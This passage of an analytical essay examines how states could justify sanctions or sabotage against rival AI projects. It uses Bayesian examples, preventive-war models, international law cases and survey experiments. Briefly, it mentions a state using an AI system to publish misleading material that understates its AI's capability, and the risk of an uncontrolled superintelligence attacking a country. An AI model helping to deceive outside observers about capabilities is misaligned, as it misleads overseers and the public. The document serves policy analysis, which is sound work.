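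The Cuban photographs came from American spy planes, not open sources. Neutral governments could not take their own, and most diplomats needed an expert to explain what the photographs showed. In those respects, Stevenson asked for as much trust as Powell did.

But Stevenson's case needed fewer steps of inference. His photographs showed the launch sites and missile equipment that the United States was complaining about. The Taji photographs showed a truck and a small building, and analysts had to infer that there were chemical shells inside the bunkers. Stevenson's claim was also confirmed quickly, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly agreed to remove the weapons three days after Stevenson spoke in 1962.

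A photograph of an AI data centre is closer to Taji, because it shows the building but not what the computers inside are doing.

### A claim, two audiences and some photographs

An invented example shows how convincing each kind of evidence can be. Suppose a treaty bans certain AI projects, and State A's intelligence service and one of State A's allies both initially think there is a 10% chance that State B is running one. The service has a 90% chance of reporting a banned project if one exists, and a 10% chance of mistakenly reporting one if none does. The service then reports a project.

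In 1,000 situations like this one, a forbidden project would exist in 100, and the service would correctly report 90 of them. No project would exist in the other 900, but the service would mistakenly report one in 90 of those. Half of its 180 reports would be right, so the service should now believe there is a 50% chance that the project exists.

The ally hears only the government's public claim. It trusts the service, but thinks there is a 40% chance that the government would make the claim whatever the service had found. It expects to hear the claim in 94% of cases where a project exists (the 40%, plus 90% of the remaining 60%) and in 46% of cases where none exists (the 40%, plus 10% of the remaining 60%). In the 1,000 situations, that makes 94 true claims and 414 false ones. The ally's belief therefore rises from 10% to only about 18.5%, even though it thinks the government is probably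 reporting honestly.

A newspaper then publishes satellite images that neither government had seen. They show a kind of construction that is four times as likely if the project exists as if it doesn't, so both audiences' odds of a project are multiplied by four. The service's odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. The ally's rise from 94:414 to 376:414, or about 48%.

| Evidence so far | Service's belief | Ally's belief |
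|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| The secret report (service) or the public claim (ally) | 50% | 18.5% |
| The same, plus the images | 80% | 48% |
| The same, after the ally has tested the secret report and found it genuine | 80% | 80% |

The images help State A a great deal, but they slightly widen the gap between the two beliefs, to about 32 percentage points. The gap remains because the images are not evidence of whether the government would have made its claim anyway. Only a test of the secret claim itself, such as letting the ally's experts examine the original report, can remove that doubt. Overwhelming public evidence would bring both audiences close to certainty, but it would also make the secret report almost unnecessary.

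The 40% figure depends on the accuser's reputation. An ally that remembered the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons might put it at 70%, and the same claim would then raise the ally's belief to only about 13%.

The example assumes that the service knows how often it is wrong. If it really raised false alarms 30% of the time, it should give its own report only a 25% chance of being true, not 50%. The intelligence failure over Iraq was partly of this kind. To correct such a mistake, an ally would have to read the report and also ask where the information came from, as the CIA tried to do with the Germans.

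### When is a belief strong enough to act on?

How sure a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let p be the probability that the forbidden project exists. If it does, acting brings a net benefit B, after subtracting the harm that the action causes. If it does not, acting brings only a cost, C. Doing nothing counts as zero. Acting is therefore worthwhile on average when

pB > (1 − p)C

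and rearranging this gives the threshold

p* = C / (B + C).

Sanctions imposed by mistake do real damage, but a government can lift them and pay compensation. If C is a third of B for sanctions, the threshold is 25%. Mistaken sabotage may kill people or start a war, so C should be larger. If it is three times B, the threshold rises to 75%.

With only the government's claim, the ally's belief is 18.5%, and it supports neither sanctions nor sabotage. Adding the images raises its belief to 48%, enough for sanctions but well short of the level needed for sabotage. The images alone, without any claim from the government, would have raised the ally's belief from 10% to about 31%, so State A could have won its support for sanctions without revealing any intelligence.

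The images settle State A's dispute with its ally over sanctions but start a more dangerous one over sabotage. Before the newspaper published them, the service's estimate of 50% was too low to justify sabotage, so the two states agreed that sabotage would be wrong and disagreed only about sanctions. Afterwards they agree on sanctions, but State A has reached 80% and now thinks sabotage is justified, while its ally does not. The ally would reach 80% too if it could test the secret report and found it genuine.

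The formula can set an alarmingly low threshold when the danger is very large. Someone who thinks that stopping a rival's superintelligence would do 99 times as much good as a mistaken attack would do harm has a threshold of just 1%. Everyone in the example started at 10%, so the formula would allow State A to sabotage State B before its intelligence service had reported anything. Defenders of early action might accept this for a true catastrophe, but a state that attacked whenever the probability was 10% would attack nine innocent rivals for every guilty one, and each of them might retaliate. A fair estimate of C has to include the risk of retaliation, and a fair estimate of B has to allow for the chance that sabotage fails.

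The formula also compares acting now with never acting. In February 2003 France proposed a third choice, longer inspections. If better evidence is likely to arrive soon and the danger is not immediate, waiting can be better than acting even when p is above the threshold.

State A and its ally may also disagree about C. Mistaken sabotage would hurt an innocent company that competes with State A's own companies, so State A might regard the damage as smaller than a neutral government would. The two states could then agree completely about the evidence and still disagree about what to do.

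### When the rival expects to be watched

The example assumes a starting chance of 10%. In reality, State B decides whether to start the project, and its decision depends partly on whether it expects anyone to notice. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) puts this decision at the center of its model of preventive war, which is a war that a state starts to stop a rival from becoming more powerful.

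Debs and Monteiro observe that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that states choose to make. Many earlier theories treated these shifts as something that happens to states, like economic growth, and as a sufficient cause of preventive war. If everyone can see the investment perfectly, Debs and Monteiro's model predicts peace, because a state that started to arm would provoke an attack before it could benefit, so it does not start. If the investment can stay hidden, a state may hope to finish a weapon before its rivals can respond. The rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

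If State A never attacked without proof, State B would have a good reason to build in secret. But if State B always built in secret, State A would have a good reason to attack without proof. And if State A always attacked, State B would gain nothing by building, so State A would have no reason to attack. The only stable pattern is for State B to build sometimes and for State A to attack sometimes.

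In a simplified version of this game, State A is willing to attack without proof only when its belief is exactly at the threshold p*. One in four of these attacks would hit an innocent target if the threshold were 75%, and three in four if it were 25%. A cheaper and more effective attack lowers the threshold, and so makes innocent victims more common. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion in their full model, with the invasion of Iraq as their main example.

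If the model is right, evidence can change what a rival does as well as what observers believe. A state that expects satellites to find a huge data centre has less reason to build one in secret, and an innocent state has a reason to make itself easy to inspect. The model also helps explain why a government might attack on weak proof without being irrational or dishonest. However, the peaceful result requires the whole investment to be visible, and much of the investment in AI consists of algorithms, which satellites cannot see.

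Other models are less pessimistic. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the common assumption that states can foresee shifts in power. When states have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, war is still possible but less likely than older models predict. This may be less reassuring for AI, where a new algorithm could make past capabilities a poor guide. *Hedging for Better Bets* finds that limited containment short of war can make a rising state's cooperation more believable, because it reduces the incentive to fake it. Moderate export controls might therefore both slow a rival and make it easier to tell whether its cooperation is sincere.

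### How public evidence can mislead

A government can give the wrong impression even when everything it publishes is true. Powell told the Council that analysts had seen suspicious truck movements at close to 30 Iraqi sites just before inspections resumed. He did not say how many sites they had been watching, or how often trucks came and went in an ordinary month. Blix later noted that Iraq was moving conventional weapons around the country, so not every movement involved banned weapons.

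An image can lose its value as evidence if it was chosen for looking suspicious. Suppose that an innocent State B has ten data centres, and that each has an independent 20% chance of looking suspicious from above. There is an 89% chance that at least one will. If State A searches all ten and publishes only the most suspicious picture, readers should give it almost no weight, because State A would nearly always find one like it even if State B were innocent. The factor of four in the earlier example holds only if the images were not chosen this way.

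Documents may also be forged. In early 2003 the IAEA received papers from several governments that described a sale of uranium by Niger to Iraq. Its experts compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government, and on 7 March the agency announced that the papers were not authentic. Four days later the CIA accepted this finding in a memo, *Iraq’s Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003). The Americans had got the papers from a foreign government and had warned the IAEA that they might be unreliable. Powell had left the story out of his speech. The forgery was exposed because people who could compare the papers with genuine letters were finally able to examine them.

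A rival may plant false information too. Arnold suggests in AI Frontiers that a state that fears sabotage could publish misleading material, perhaps with an AI system's help, to make its AI look less advanced than it is. Outsiders who relied on published models and papers would then be confident that they had nothing to worry about.

Repetition causes a different kind of error, in which one source is counted several times. Curveball seemed to have support from three other people, yet the official estimate depended almost entirely on him. The same thing can happen in public without anyone lying, when a think tank estimates the size of a data centre, two newspapers report the estimate and a minister cites all three. If the ally in the example mistook three articles about the same photographs for three independent discoveries, it would multiply the odds by four three times instead of once. Its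 belief would rise to 94%, far above the threshold for sabotage, instead of 48%.

Finally, analysts can misread a good picture, as Epoch AI did with the cooling equipment at Microsoft's Wisconsin site. The researchers could recognise the mistake from outside because the resulting power figure was implausibly high.

Satellite images had drawn attention to buildings that Iraq had built or rebuilt since the inspectors left in 1998. The images were accurate, and new buildings at such sites were a fair reason for suspicion. The IAEA had to go inside the buildings to check, and it found no sign of nuclear activity in any of them.

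## Does the law require a state to show its evidence?

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, opened hearings in the *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003) twelve days after Colin Powell's speech to the Security Council. American lawyers argued that the United States had acted in self-defence when it attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988. Like Powell, they relied partly on pictures taken from above. No rule set how much proof Powell had to give the Council, but the lawyers had to prove their case to the judges, who found that they had not done so.

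The legality of a state's action depends on whether the facts justify it. Whether the state must disclose those facts, and to whom, is a separate question. A state may be entitled to act without telling the public why, and its action can be illegal even if it publishes everything it knows.

### Force and self-defence

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". A missile strike on a data centre would plainly be a use of force. Helal (2019) argues in *On Coercion in International Law* that a cyberattack also breaks the ban if it causes physical destruction of sufficient gravity, scale and effects. On this view, State A could not avoid the ban by using hackers to burn out the transformers.

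The ban also covers threats. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court reasoned that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. State A might therefore break the law simply by announcing that it would bomb State B's data centre.

Article 51 of the UN Charter requires a state that uses force in self-defence to report this to the Security Council immediately, but not to attach evidence. The International Court of Justice noted in its 1986 judgment on American operations against Nicaragua that a missing report may suggest the state did not believe it was defending itself. In October 1987 the United States reported its first attack on Iranian oil platforms in a letter that listed Iranian misdeeds. The United States had to prove them only because Iran sued five years later under an old treaty of friendship between the two countries.

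### The tanker and the oil platforms

On 16 October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later, American forces wrecked one Iranian oil platform and badly damaged a second. The second platform was not part of the original plan, and a Pentagon spokesman reportedly called it a "target of opportunity".

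The International Court of Justice's full judgment, *Plates-formes pétrolières* (2003), describes the American evidence, which included satellite or aerial images of four alleged missile sites under Iranian control and an expert's report on them. Investigators had recovered no pieces of the missile that hit the tanker, so another expert relied on fragments from similar attacks earlier that year. Two Kuwaiti officers testified that soldiers stationed on nearby islands had seen missile launches.

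The Court found this evidence insufficient to show that Iran was responsible. The images were evidence that Iran had missile sites, but the judges needed to know who had fired one particular missile. Even if Iran had fired it, the United States would have had trouble showing that it was the target of an armed attack, because a missile launched from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at a specific ship.

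In April 1988 an American warship struck a mine, and four days later American forces destroyed two more Iranian oil complexes. Other mines found in the area had serial numbers matching Iranian ones. The Court called the evidence of Iranian responsibility "highly suggestive" but not conclusive. The United States still did not have to pay compensation, because the Court decided that the attacks had not interfered with the US-Iranian trade that the treaty protected.

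The Court never stated how strong the evidence had to be. Higgins voted with the majority but criticised this omission in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* (2003). According to James Green's *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, a standard had been emerging from the Nicaragua and Oil Platforms cases, but a 2005 judgment on Uganda's operations in Congo made the standard unclear again. *Consistency in the ICJ’s Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) identifies three different standards in the Court's decisions. Under the least demanding, the judges accept a party's evidence if the other side does not rebut it. So a government considering a strike won't find a required level of probability in the Court's decisions.

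A state may also lack evidence because its opponent holds it. *Separate Opinion of Judge Owada* says this kind of asymmetry complicated the Oil Platforms case, and that the Court should have taken a more active part in finding facts. The asymmetry would be severe in a dispute over AI, because the best evidence would usually be on the accused company's computers.

### What the Nicaragua judges believed

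Nicaragua sued the United States in 1984 for mining its harbours and supporting the contras, rebels who were fighting its government. The United States answered that it was helping to defend Nicaragua's neighbours, chiefly El Salvador, where it said Nicaragua was arming rebels. The International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* recounts that the United States lost a preliminary ruling and announced in January 1985 that it would take no further part. Robinson (1985), then the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the UN Charter leaves such claims of self-defence to the Security Council, where the United States could veto any decision.

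The judges continued without the Americans. They accepted that weapons had passed through Nicaragua to El Salvador until early 1981. They found too little evidence that the flow was significant after that, or that Nicaragua's government was responsible for it at any time. They also held that supplying weapons to rebels is not an armed attack. The American defence therefore failed on both the facts and the law, and better intelligence could have changed only the findings of fact.

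The International Court of Justice also said that press reports can support other evidence but are not proof by themselves. Many reports from one source count for no more than that source. The Court treats ministers' testimony with "great reserve" unless they admit something that hurts their own side. Under these rules, a foreign minister's public accusation against a rival's AI project would carry little weight, and so would twenty newspaper articles repeating it.

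Refusing to comment didn't protect the United States either. After an attack on Nicaraguan oil tanks, a reporter asked President Reagan whether Americans had a right to know about the CIA's role. Reagan defended covert action and replied that "you can't let your people know without letting the wrong people know". He would not comment on the attack itself, and the Court treated this refusal as an admission that the United States was involved in some way.

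### Could building advanced AI count as an armed attack?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the response to a bid for AI dominance as "preventive sabotage". Preventive sabotage is hard to justify as self-defence, because a company that trains a model has not attacked anyone. The Nicaragua judgment also weakens the self-defence argument. The United States had complained that Nicaragua's army was too large, and the Court replied that international law limits a state's weapons only through rules the state has accepted. It is hard to see why the same reasoning would not allow a state to build an AI system that frightens its neighbours.

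The best reply is that a state need not wait to be attacked before defending itself. The Court expressed no view on this in the Nicaragua case, and lawyers disagree. Some read Article 51 literally, as allowing self-defence only if an armed attack occurs. The American and British governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack, an idea that goes back to a dispute over the steamer *Caroline*, which British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a fairly flexible test based on factors including how probable and serious the attack is and whether there is likely to be another chance to stop it.

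Even under Bethlehem's test, State A would need evidence of a coming attack. The engineer's schedule shows that State B's company intends to build something dangerous, but not that anyone intends to use it against State A. The closest historical parallel is probably Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. Israel argued that Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

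Loss of control fits the law even less well, since an AI system could do enormous harm without any government having planned an attack. If such a system attacked another country, the attack might well be grave enough to permit self-defence. But Article 51 was written for attacks, not for hazards such as a training run that may or may not produce such a system.

*Article XII*, part of a draft treaty published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would settle the matter by agreement. Its parties would recognise that developing superintelligence anywhere threatens them all, and that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". This could influence how lawyers read Article 51 of the UN Charter, but it could not bind a state outside the treaty. The Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

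The Security Council has more freedom, because it can order sanctions or authorise force against a "threat to the peace" even if nobody has broken a rule. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general recommended that states with good evidence of a more distant danger take that evidence to the Council instead of acting alone. Public evidence might win votes there against an AI project in a small country, but it would be unlikely to produce action against the United States or China, because each has a veto.

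### Countermeasures and cyber sabotage

State A's hackers might corrupt the company's training data without damaging any equipment. The blog post *Sabotage* (2023) outlines a book chapter in which Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen examine this kind of operation against Chinese AI. The chapter starts with the law on the use of force, then turns to other rules, including the ban on intervention in another state's affairs.

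The ban on intervention protects the choices a state is free to make for itself. Helal defines these as matters on which the state has accepted no international obligations, and argues that a cyberattack that interferes with them is unlawful even if it destroys nothing physical. He thinks hacking a network only to collect information violates sovereignty but not the ban on intervention. The British government does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, so it would probably be more tolerant of such spying. Corrupting a training run to make State B change its AI policy would be hard to defend on either view.

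State A could call the operation a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. The UN's International Law Commission set out the usual conditions in 2001. The target must have breached an obligation owed to the responding state. The response must not involve force, must be proportionate, and should be reversible as far as possible. The responding state should normally ask the target to comply first, though it can skip some warning steps in an emergency.

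A state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk. If State A takes them because it sincerely but wrongly believes that State B has broken a treaty, State A has acted unlawfully. This gives State A a strong reason to check its evidence, but the law does not require it to show the evidence to anyone beforehand.

Finding a breach is harder, because no treaty in force limits how capable an AI system may be or how much computing power a country may use to train one. Some AI projects could break other rules. For example, a state that used AI to develop biological weapons would violate the Biological Weapons Convention. States also have a general duty not to knowingly let their territory be used to harm other states. A lawyer might argue that a government breaches this duty if it allows a reckless experiment with superintelligence. However, no international court has applied the duty to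 AI development, and experts disagree about how dangerous such an experiment would be.

The American accusations against Chinese companies in 2026 would be a weak basis for countermeasures. Using fake accounts to distil Claude may break a contract or American law without breaking international law. Countermeasures are also taken against states, and the American agencies did not allege that Beijing had directed the campaigns.

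State A has one other argument, the plea of necessity, which doesn't require the other state to have done anything wrong. Necessity can excuse an unlawful act if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger and does not seriously damage another state's essential interests. Strong evidence of an approaching catastrophe would greatly help State A's case. But the plea would fail if State A could have reduced the danger through talks, inspections or export controls. Necessity also cannot excuse armed aggression.

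### Do accusers have to publish?

States have discussed disclosing evidence most fully in relation to cyberattacks. In 2015 and 2021, groups of government experts at the United Nations agreed that accusations that a state has committed wrongful acts should be substantiated. The 2021 report also urges states to consider technical evidence and the wider context before naming a culprit, and encourages the victim and the suspected state to consult each other. The reports' norms are voluntary. "Substantiated" also does not have to mean "published", so a government could satisfy itself in private and claim to have complied.

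Several Western governments deny any legal duty to publish their evidence. Brian Egan, the US State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that international law does not oblige a state to reveal its evidence before responding to a cyberattack, though it might face political pressure to do so. Jeremy Wright, the British attorney general, took the same position in 2018, and the German government did so in 2021. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a widely used guide to the law of cyber operations, says that disclosure can be prudent but that there is too little state practice to establish a duty.

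The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr argued in 2020 that states should create a rule requiring any government that publicly blames another state for a cyberattack to give enough evidence for others to cross-check the claim. Russia and China have also demanded that accusers produce proof. Both have an interest in such a rule because they are often accused, but governments that prefer to keep their evidence secret also have an interest in opposing it.

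These arguments mostly concern states that say someone has hacked them. In the case of AI sabotage, that would be State B, which would have to substantiate its claim that State A had corrupted its training data, while State A could stay silent. A disclosure rule that covered only cyberattacks could therefore burden the victim of sabotage more than the saboteur, unless the saboteur also had to justify its own suspicions.

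### Sanctions and the Kadi judgment

Sanctions usually need less justification under international law. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that a state may stop trading with another whenever it likes, unless a treaty or other specific obligation prevents it. The Court judged each American measure against Nicaragua separately. Helal agrees that export controls, asset freezes and boycotts are lawful in themselves, but argues that they can become part of an unlawful intervention if a state combines them with something illegal, such as a destructive cyberattack. On this view, State A's chip restrictions might become harder to defend once it had also launched cyberattacks.

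A state can restrict exports to a rival's AI companies without proving that they have done anything wrong. The duty to show evidence comes mostly from domestic or EU law, and it applies when a sanctioned person or company goes to court.

The leading European case concerned Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The EU froze his assets in 2001 because the UN Security Council had listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. Kadi denied any involvement in terrorism and spent years trying to learn what the evidence was. In a 2013 judgment known as Kadi II, the EU's highest court ruled in his favour. The court found that most of the stated reasons for listing him were specific enough for him to answer, but that the EU authorities had produced no information or evidence to support them.

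The judges required the authorities to prove at least one reason that was specific enough, supported by evidence and sufficient by itself to justify the sanctions. Kadi did not have to disprove it. The authorities did not have to publish everything, and a court could examine secret material that Kadi was not allowed to see, though it would have to consider how far he had been able to respond. If the authorities refused to give the court the material, the judges would decide based on what they had.

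EU governments have been reluctant to give secret intelligence to the courts, so the EU has built many of its sanctions cases from news articles, company records and websites. A sanctioned person can read this evidence and challenge it point by point. In 2023 a court annulled the sanctions against Violetta Prigozhina, the mother of the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, partly because she no longer owned the company that the EU had cited. The EU made this error even though it used public evidence, but the error was easy to expose because the evidence was public.

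If the EU froze an AI company's assets, it would probably use the same kind of file. But if the EU's reasons concerned the company's plans rather than its data centres, a court might have to examine intelligence in private.

### The Entity List and Xiaomi

American export controls require much less disclosure. Officials can add a company to the Entity List if "specific and articulable facts" give them reasonable cause to believe that it has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Because a significant risk is enough, the Megaspeed listing could rest on a risk of diversion alone. The test requires more than a hunch, but it does not require officials to publish the facts.

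A committee drawn from several departments makes the decision, and Bot Mutiny notes that it can act without first asking for public comment. The committee can add a company to the list by majority vote. Listed companies can ask to be removed, but removal requires a unanimous vote. Congress has also exempted these decisions from most of the court review that other agencies face.

Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, was able to challenge its place on a different American list. In January 2021 the Defense Department designated it a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from investing in it. Xiaomi sued, and in March Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the designation.

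The department had relied mainly on two public facts. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, had received a Chinese government award for service to the state, and the company planned to invest heavily in 5G and AI. The judge observed that more than 500 business leaders had won the award since 2004, and that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. The law required that Xiaomi be "affiliated" with the Chinese military or government, which he interpreted to mean controlled by them, and he found that neither fact was substantial evidence of such control. The department dropped the designation in May.

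Xiaomi won because the award and the investment plans did not support the government's conclusion, even though both were real and anyone could have checked them. A photograph of an AI data centre could fail in court for the same reason if the government offered it as proof of a military purpose.

The Defense Department now uses a newer law, in which Congress broadened the definition a company must meet to be listed. This changed what the department has to prove and made a listing easier to defend. In September 2025 a judge in the same court upheld the listing of DJI, a Chinese drone maker, under that law, though he rejected several of the department's reasons.

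The table compares the main requirements.

| Measure | What must be true | Who must see the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Force in self-defence | An armed attack has happened or, on a wider view, is imminent | Nobody beforehand, but judges may examine it later if they have jurisdiction |
| Cyber countermeasure | The target state has broken an obligation owed to the state that responds | Nobody beforehand, but judges may examine it later if they have jurisdiction |
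| EU sanctions | At least one specific, supported reason justifies the listing | The court if there is a challenge, and normally the listed party |
| Entity List | Specific facts give reasonable cause to believe there is a violation or significant risk | The officials on the committee |
| US military-company list | The company meets the legal definition | A federal judge, if the company sues |

### Why proof is not enough without a rule

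Suppose State A publishes its whole file on State B's company, and independent experts confirm that the company will start an intelligence recursion next month. State A has proved what the company will do, but not that State B is breaking any international rule. State A may stop selling chips to the company, but it still has no right to take countermeasures, and no right of self-defence unless an attack has occurred or is imminent. Only the narrow plea of necessity might excuse non-forcible sabotage, and State A would have to show that nothing else could work.

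A treaty limiting AI would change this by creating an obligation that State B could break. If the treaty banned undeclared data centres, for example, State A could prove a breach without proving what the company intended. It could then lawfully respond with proportionate countermeasures, unless the treaty had its own procedure that State A had to use first.

A breach would not by itself permit a missile strike. The United States had also accused Nicaragua of breaking promises about free elections and human rights. The International Court of Justice found no binding commitment to hold elections, and added that even a binding one would not have justified force. Nicaragua had made its promises to the Organization of American States, so that organisation, not the United States alone, was responsible for monitoring them. If an AI treaty gave an international inspectorate the same role, State A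 might have to take its evidence there first.

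## Does public evidence make coercion fairer or more widely accepted?

International law rarely requires a state to explain itself before it acts, but many people would still think it unfair to wreck a company's data centre without telling anyone why.

### Kant's publicity test

In his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*, Immanuel Kant proposed a test for actions that affect other people's rights. Such an action is unjust if the person taking it could not publicly admit the maxim, or general rule, behind it. Kant reasoned that a rule everyone would oppose as soon as they heard it must threaten them all with injustice.

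One of Kant's examples is close to the argument over MAIM. He thought weaker states may not join in attacking a neighbour that has grown formidable but has not yet harmed any of them. If they announced that they attack any neighbour that becomes too strong, the neighbour would attack them first, so announcing the rule would defeat its purpose.

Supporters of MAIM could answer with another of Kant's principles, which approves of rules that need publicity to succeed. A threat of sabotage can't deter a government that has never heard it. But an extortionist also needs his victims to hear the threat, so needing publicity isn't enough to make a rule just.

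Kant admitted that a state with decisively superior power does not need to hide its rules. *Affirmative Principle of Publicity* (2009), a commentary on Kant's essay, explains that his publicity test fails in this case because opposition cannot defeat such a state's plans. For example, a state with far better hackers than its rivals could announce that it will cripple every foreign AI project while continuing its own. Kant's test would not show that this policy is unjust.

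The test also applies to rules rather than evidence. State A could announce that it will sabotage any company that removes human supervision from AI research, and still keep the engineer's schedule secret. Other states could then object to the rule, but they could not tell whether State A was applying it honestly.

### Judging the accuser

*The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane 2004) proposes a procedure to deal with both problems. It defines preventive force as military action against a harm that is neither happening nor imminent. Buchanan and Keohane think such force can be justified, but only under rules that protect weak countries from unjustified attacks.

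A state that wants to act first makes a contract with a diverse group of other states. It presents its evidence to the UN Security Council and agrees in advance that an impartial body will review the operation afterwards. The reviewers judge whether the state's claims were accurate and its actions proportionate, and the state faces penalties if they were not. States that opposed the action can also face penalties if the review finds that they were wrong. If the Council blocks the proposal, the state can take it to a coalition of democracies that conducts its own reviews.

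A government that expects a review has reason not to exaggerate, and its critics have reason not to dismiss good evidence. Buchanan and Keohane also suggest that governments could put money in escrow beforehand, so that a powerful state could not refuse to pay compensation. Under Article 51, by contrast, a state that claims self-defence reports on its own actions and faces no penalty for a poor report.

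Lee (2005) objected in *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* that a state must be morally liable before others may attack it, and that expected aggression does not make it liable. On this view, even perfect evidence that a state will attack next year does not justify bombing it now. Buchanan and Keohane cite the criminal law of conspiracy, which can punish people before they carry out a planned crime. The comparison works for a government that is preparing an attack, but less well for a company that expects its new AI system to be safe.

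The United States or China could also veto both the operation and the review. Buchanan and Keohane would treat votes on the review as procedural, so no veto would apply. But they also quote a scholar who compares the veto to an electrical fuse because it shuts the Council down before the Council can take sides in a conflict between great powers. China is also unlikely to accept a coalition of democracies as a neutral judge. Buchanan and Keohane later came to prefer having a state agree in advance to intervention on its own territory if certain conditions are met. An AI treaty could include such a clause, though the states that most worry their rivals might not sign it.

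After sabotage, reviewers might never learn what the AI system could have done, but they could still compare State A's public claims with its secret files and find out whether the state had exaggerated.

### What openness gives the accused

When an accused state can see the evidence against it, it can respond. On 1 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's inspectors reported on Iran's nuclear programme, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, published a detailed reply. According to OPB's *Iranian FM stresses cooperation after watchdog report on rising uranium stockpile* (2025), he rejected many of the findings and pointed out that 493 of the agency's 682 inspections in 32 countries had taken place in Iran. Readers could judge whether the frequency of inspections was a good answer to the report of a growing stockpile.

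Public evidence also lets the accused correct mistakes. If State A published the engineer's schedule, the company might be able to show that it had postponed the experiment. It could also change course by keeping its human supervisors and inviting experts to confirm that it had done so. The company can do either only if State A publishes before it acts and is specific about the danger. If State A has already destroyed the data centre, the company can use the evidence only to ask for compensation.

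Making evidence public does not make a response proportionate. A genuine schedule might justify a demand for inspections without justifying an attack that also cuts off a hospital's computers. A true accusation also does not give State A the right to carry out the punishment itself.

Public evidence about State B also does not cover State A's own project. A government whose own companies plan the same experiment sounds weak when it pleads self-defence, as Hendrycks and Khoja do for MAIM. Iran's critics faced a similar complaint. The Intercept (2025) notes that Israel, which went to war to stop an Iranian bomb, has an estimated 90 nuclear warheads. State A could treat State B more equally by opening its own data centres to the same tests, though this would be a far greater sacrifice than publishing a file on its rival.

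### The accuser's own public

People can accept coercion that is unfair, or accept it for false reasons. During NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo, German ministers publicised "Operation Horseshoe", an alleged Yugoslav plan to expel Kosovo's Albanians. Just Security's *Ukraine and the New Politics of Faux Transparency* notes that the alleged plan was later largely debunked. Opinion surveys can therefore show whether evidence increases support for coercion, but they can't establish that the evidence is accurate or the coercion fair.

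None of the survey experiments on these questions concerns AI. The closest ones study cyberattacks, where the public also depends on experts to say what happened.

*Cheerleading in Cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2022) tested how Americans respond when different groups endorse a claim about who carried out a cyberattack. Both Democrats and Republicans responded much more favourably to independent experts than to the intelligence agencies. A government might therefore gain more support at home by letting university researchers check its evidence than by releasing another official statement.

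Public support also depends on how certain the accusation is. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) reports an experiment in which 2,025 Americans considered cyberattacks that varied in the likely culprit and in how sure investigators were. Participants supported retaliation less when investigators were less sure, especially when the suspect was an ally. When the evidence was ambiguous, they relied on their existing views of the suspected country. Americans who read a vague accusation against a Chinese AI company may do the same.

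The public doesn't always demand evidence, though. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) uses two survey experiments to argue that comments from unnamed officials can raise support for military force, because people infer that the operation will succeed. Other American survey research finds that citizens care much more about a foreign policy's results than about whether the government made it in secret. They object to secrecy mainly when it brings no clear operational advantage. A government that only wants its own voters' support may not need to publish much evidence.

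Endorsement by an international body also raises public support. In two experiments with national samples of Americans, support for a US military intervention was six to ten percentage points higher when the Security Council had approved it unanimously than when some members had dissented. A unanimous vote gives people a simple reason for confidence, even if they never look at the evidence. The Council would never unanimously approve an operation against China, because China is a member.

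### Foreign publics

Foreign audiences can be much harder to win over. *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States* (Chaudoin and Lim, 2025) surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey in October 2024. These countries had not joined the sanctions on Russia, but were not firmly on its side.

All participants read that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. One group also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, another read the same accusation from the International Criminal Court (ICC), and a control group read no accusation. All participants then estimated, on a 100-point scale, how likely it was that Russian leaders had committed war crimes.

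On average, the American accusation made people slightly less likely to believe that Russia was guilty, and the ICC's accusation had almost no effect, because it made some people more likely to believe this and others less likely. The table splits respondents at the median by their earlier belief in Russia's guilt and by their trust in the accuser. It gives each group's change in points compared with the control group.

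| Respondents before the accusation | ICC accuses | United States accuses |
|---|---|---|
| Doubted Russia's guilt, trusted the accuser | +2.8 | −0.3 |
| Doubted Russia's guilt, distrusted the accuser | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| Believed Russia guilty, trusted the accuser | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Believed Russia guilty, distrusted the accuser | −3.0 | −4.4 |

Only the two large drops after the American accusation are individually statistically significant at the 5% level. But the ICC's effects on the most persuadable and most resistant respondents, +2.8 and −3.0, clearly differ from each other. Among the people it persuaded, the ICC also raised support for military and non-military aid to Ukraine by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. These changes are small, but respondents had read only one extra sentence.

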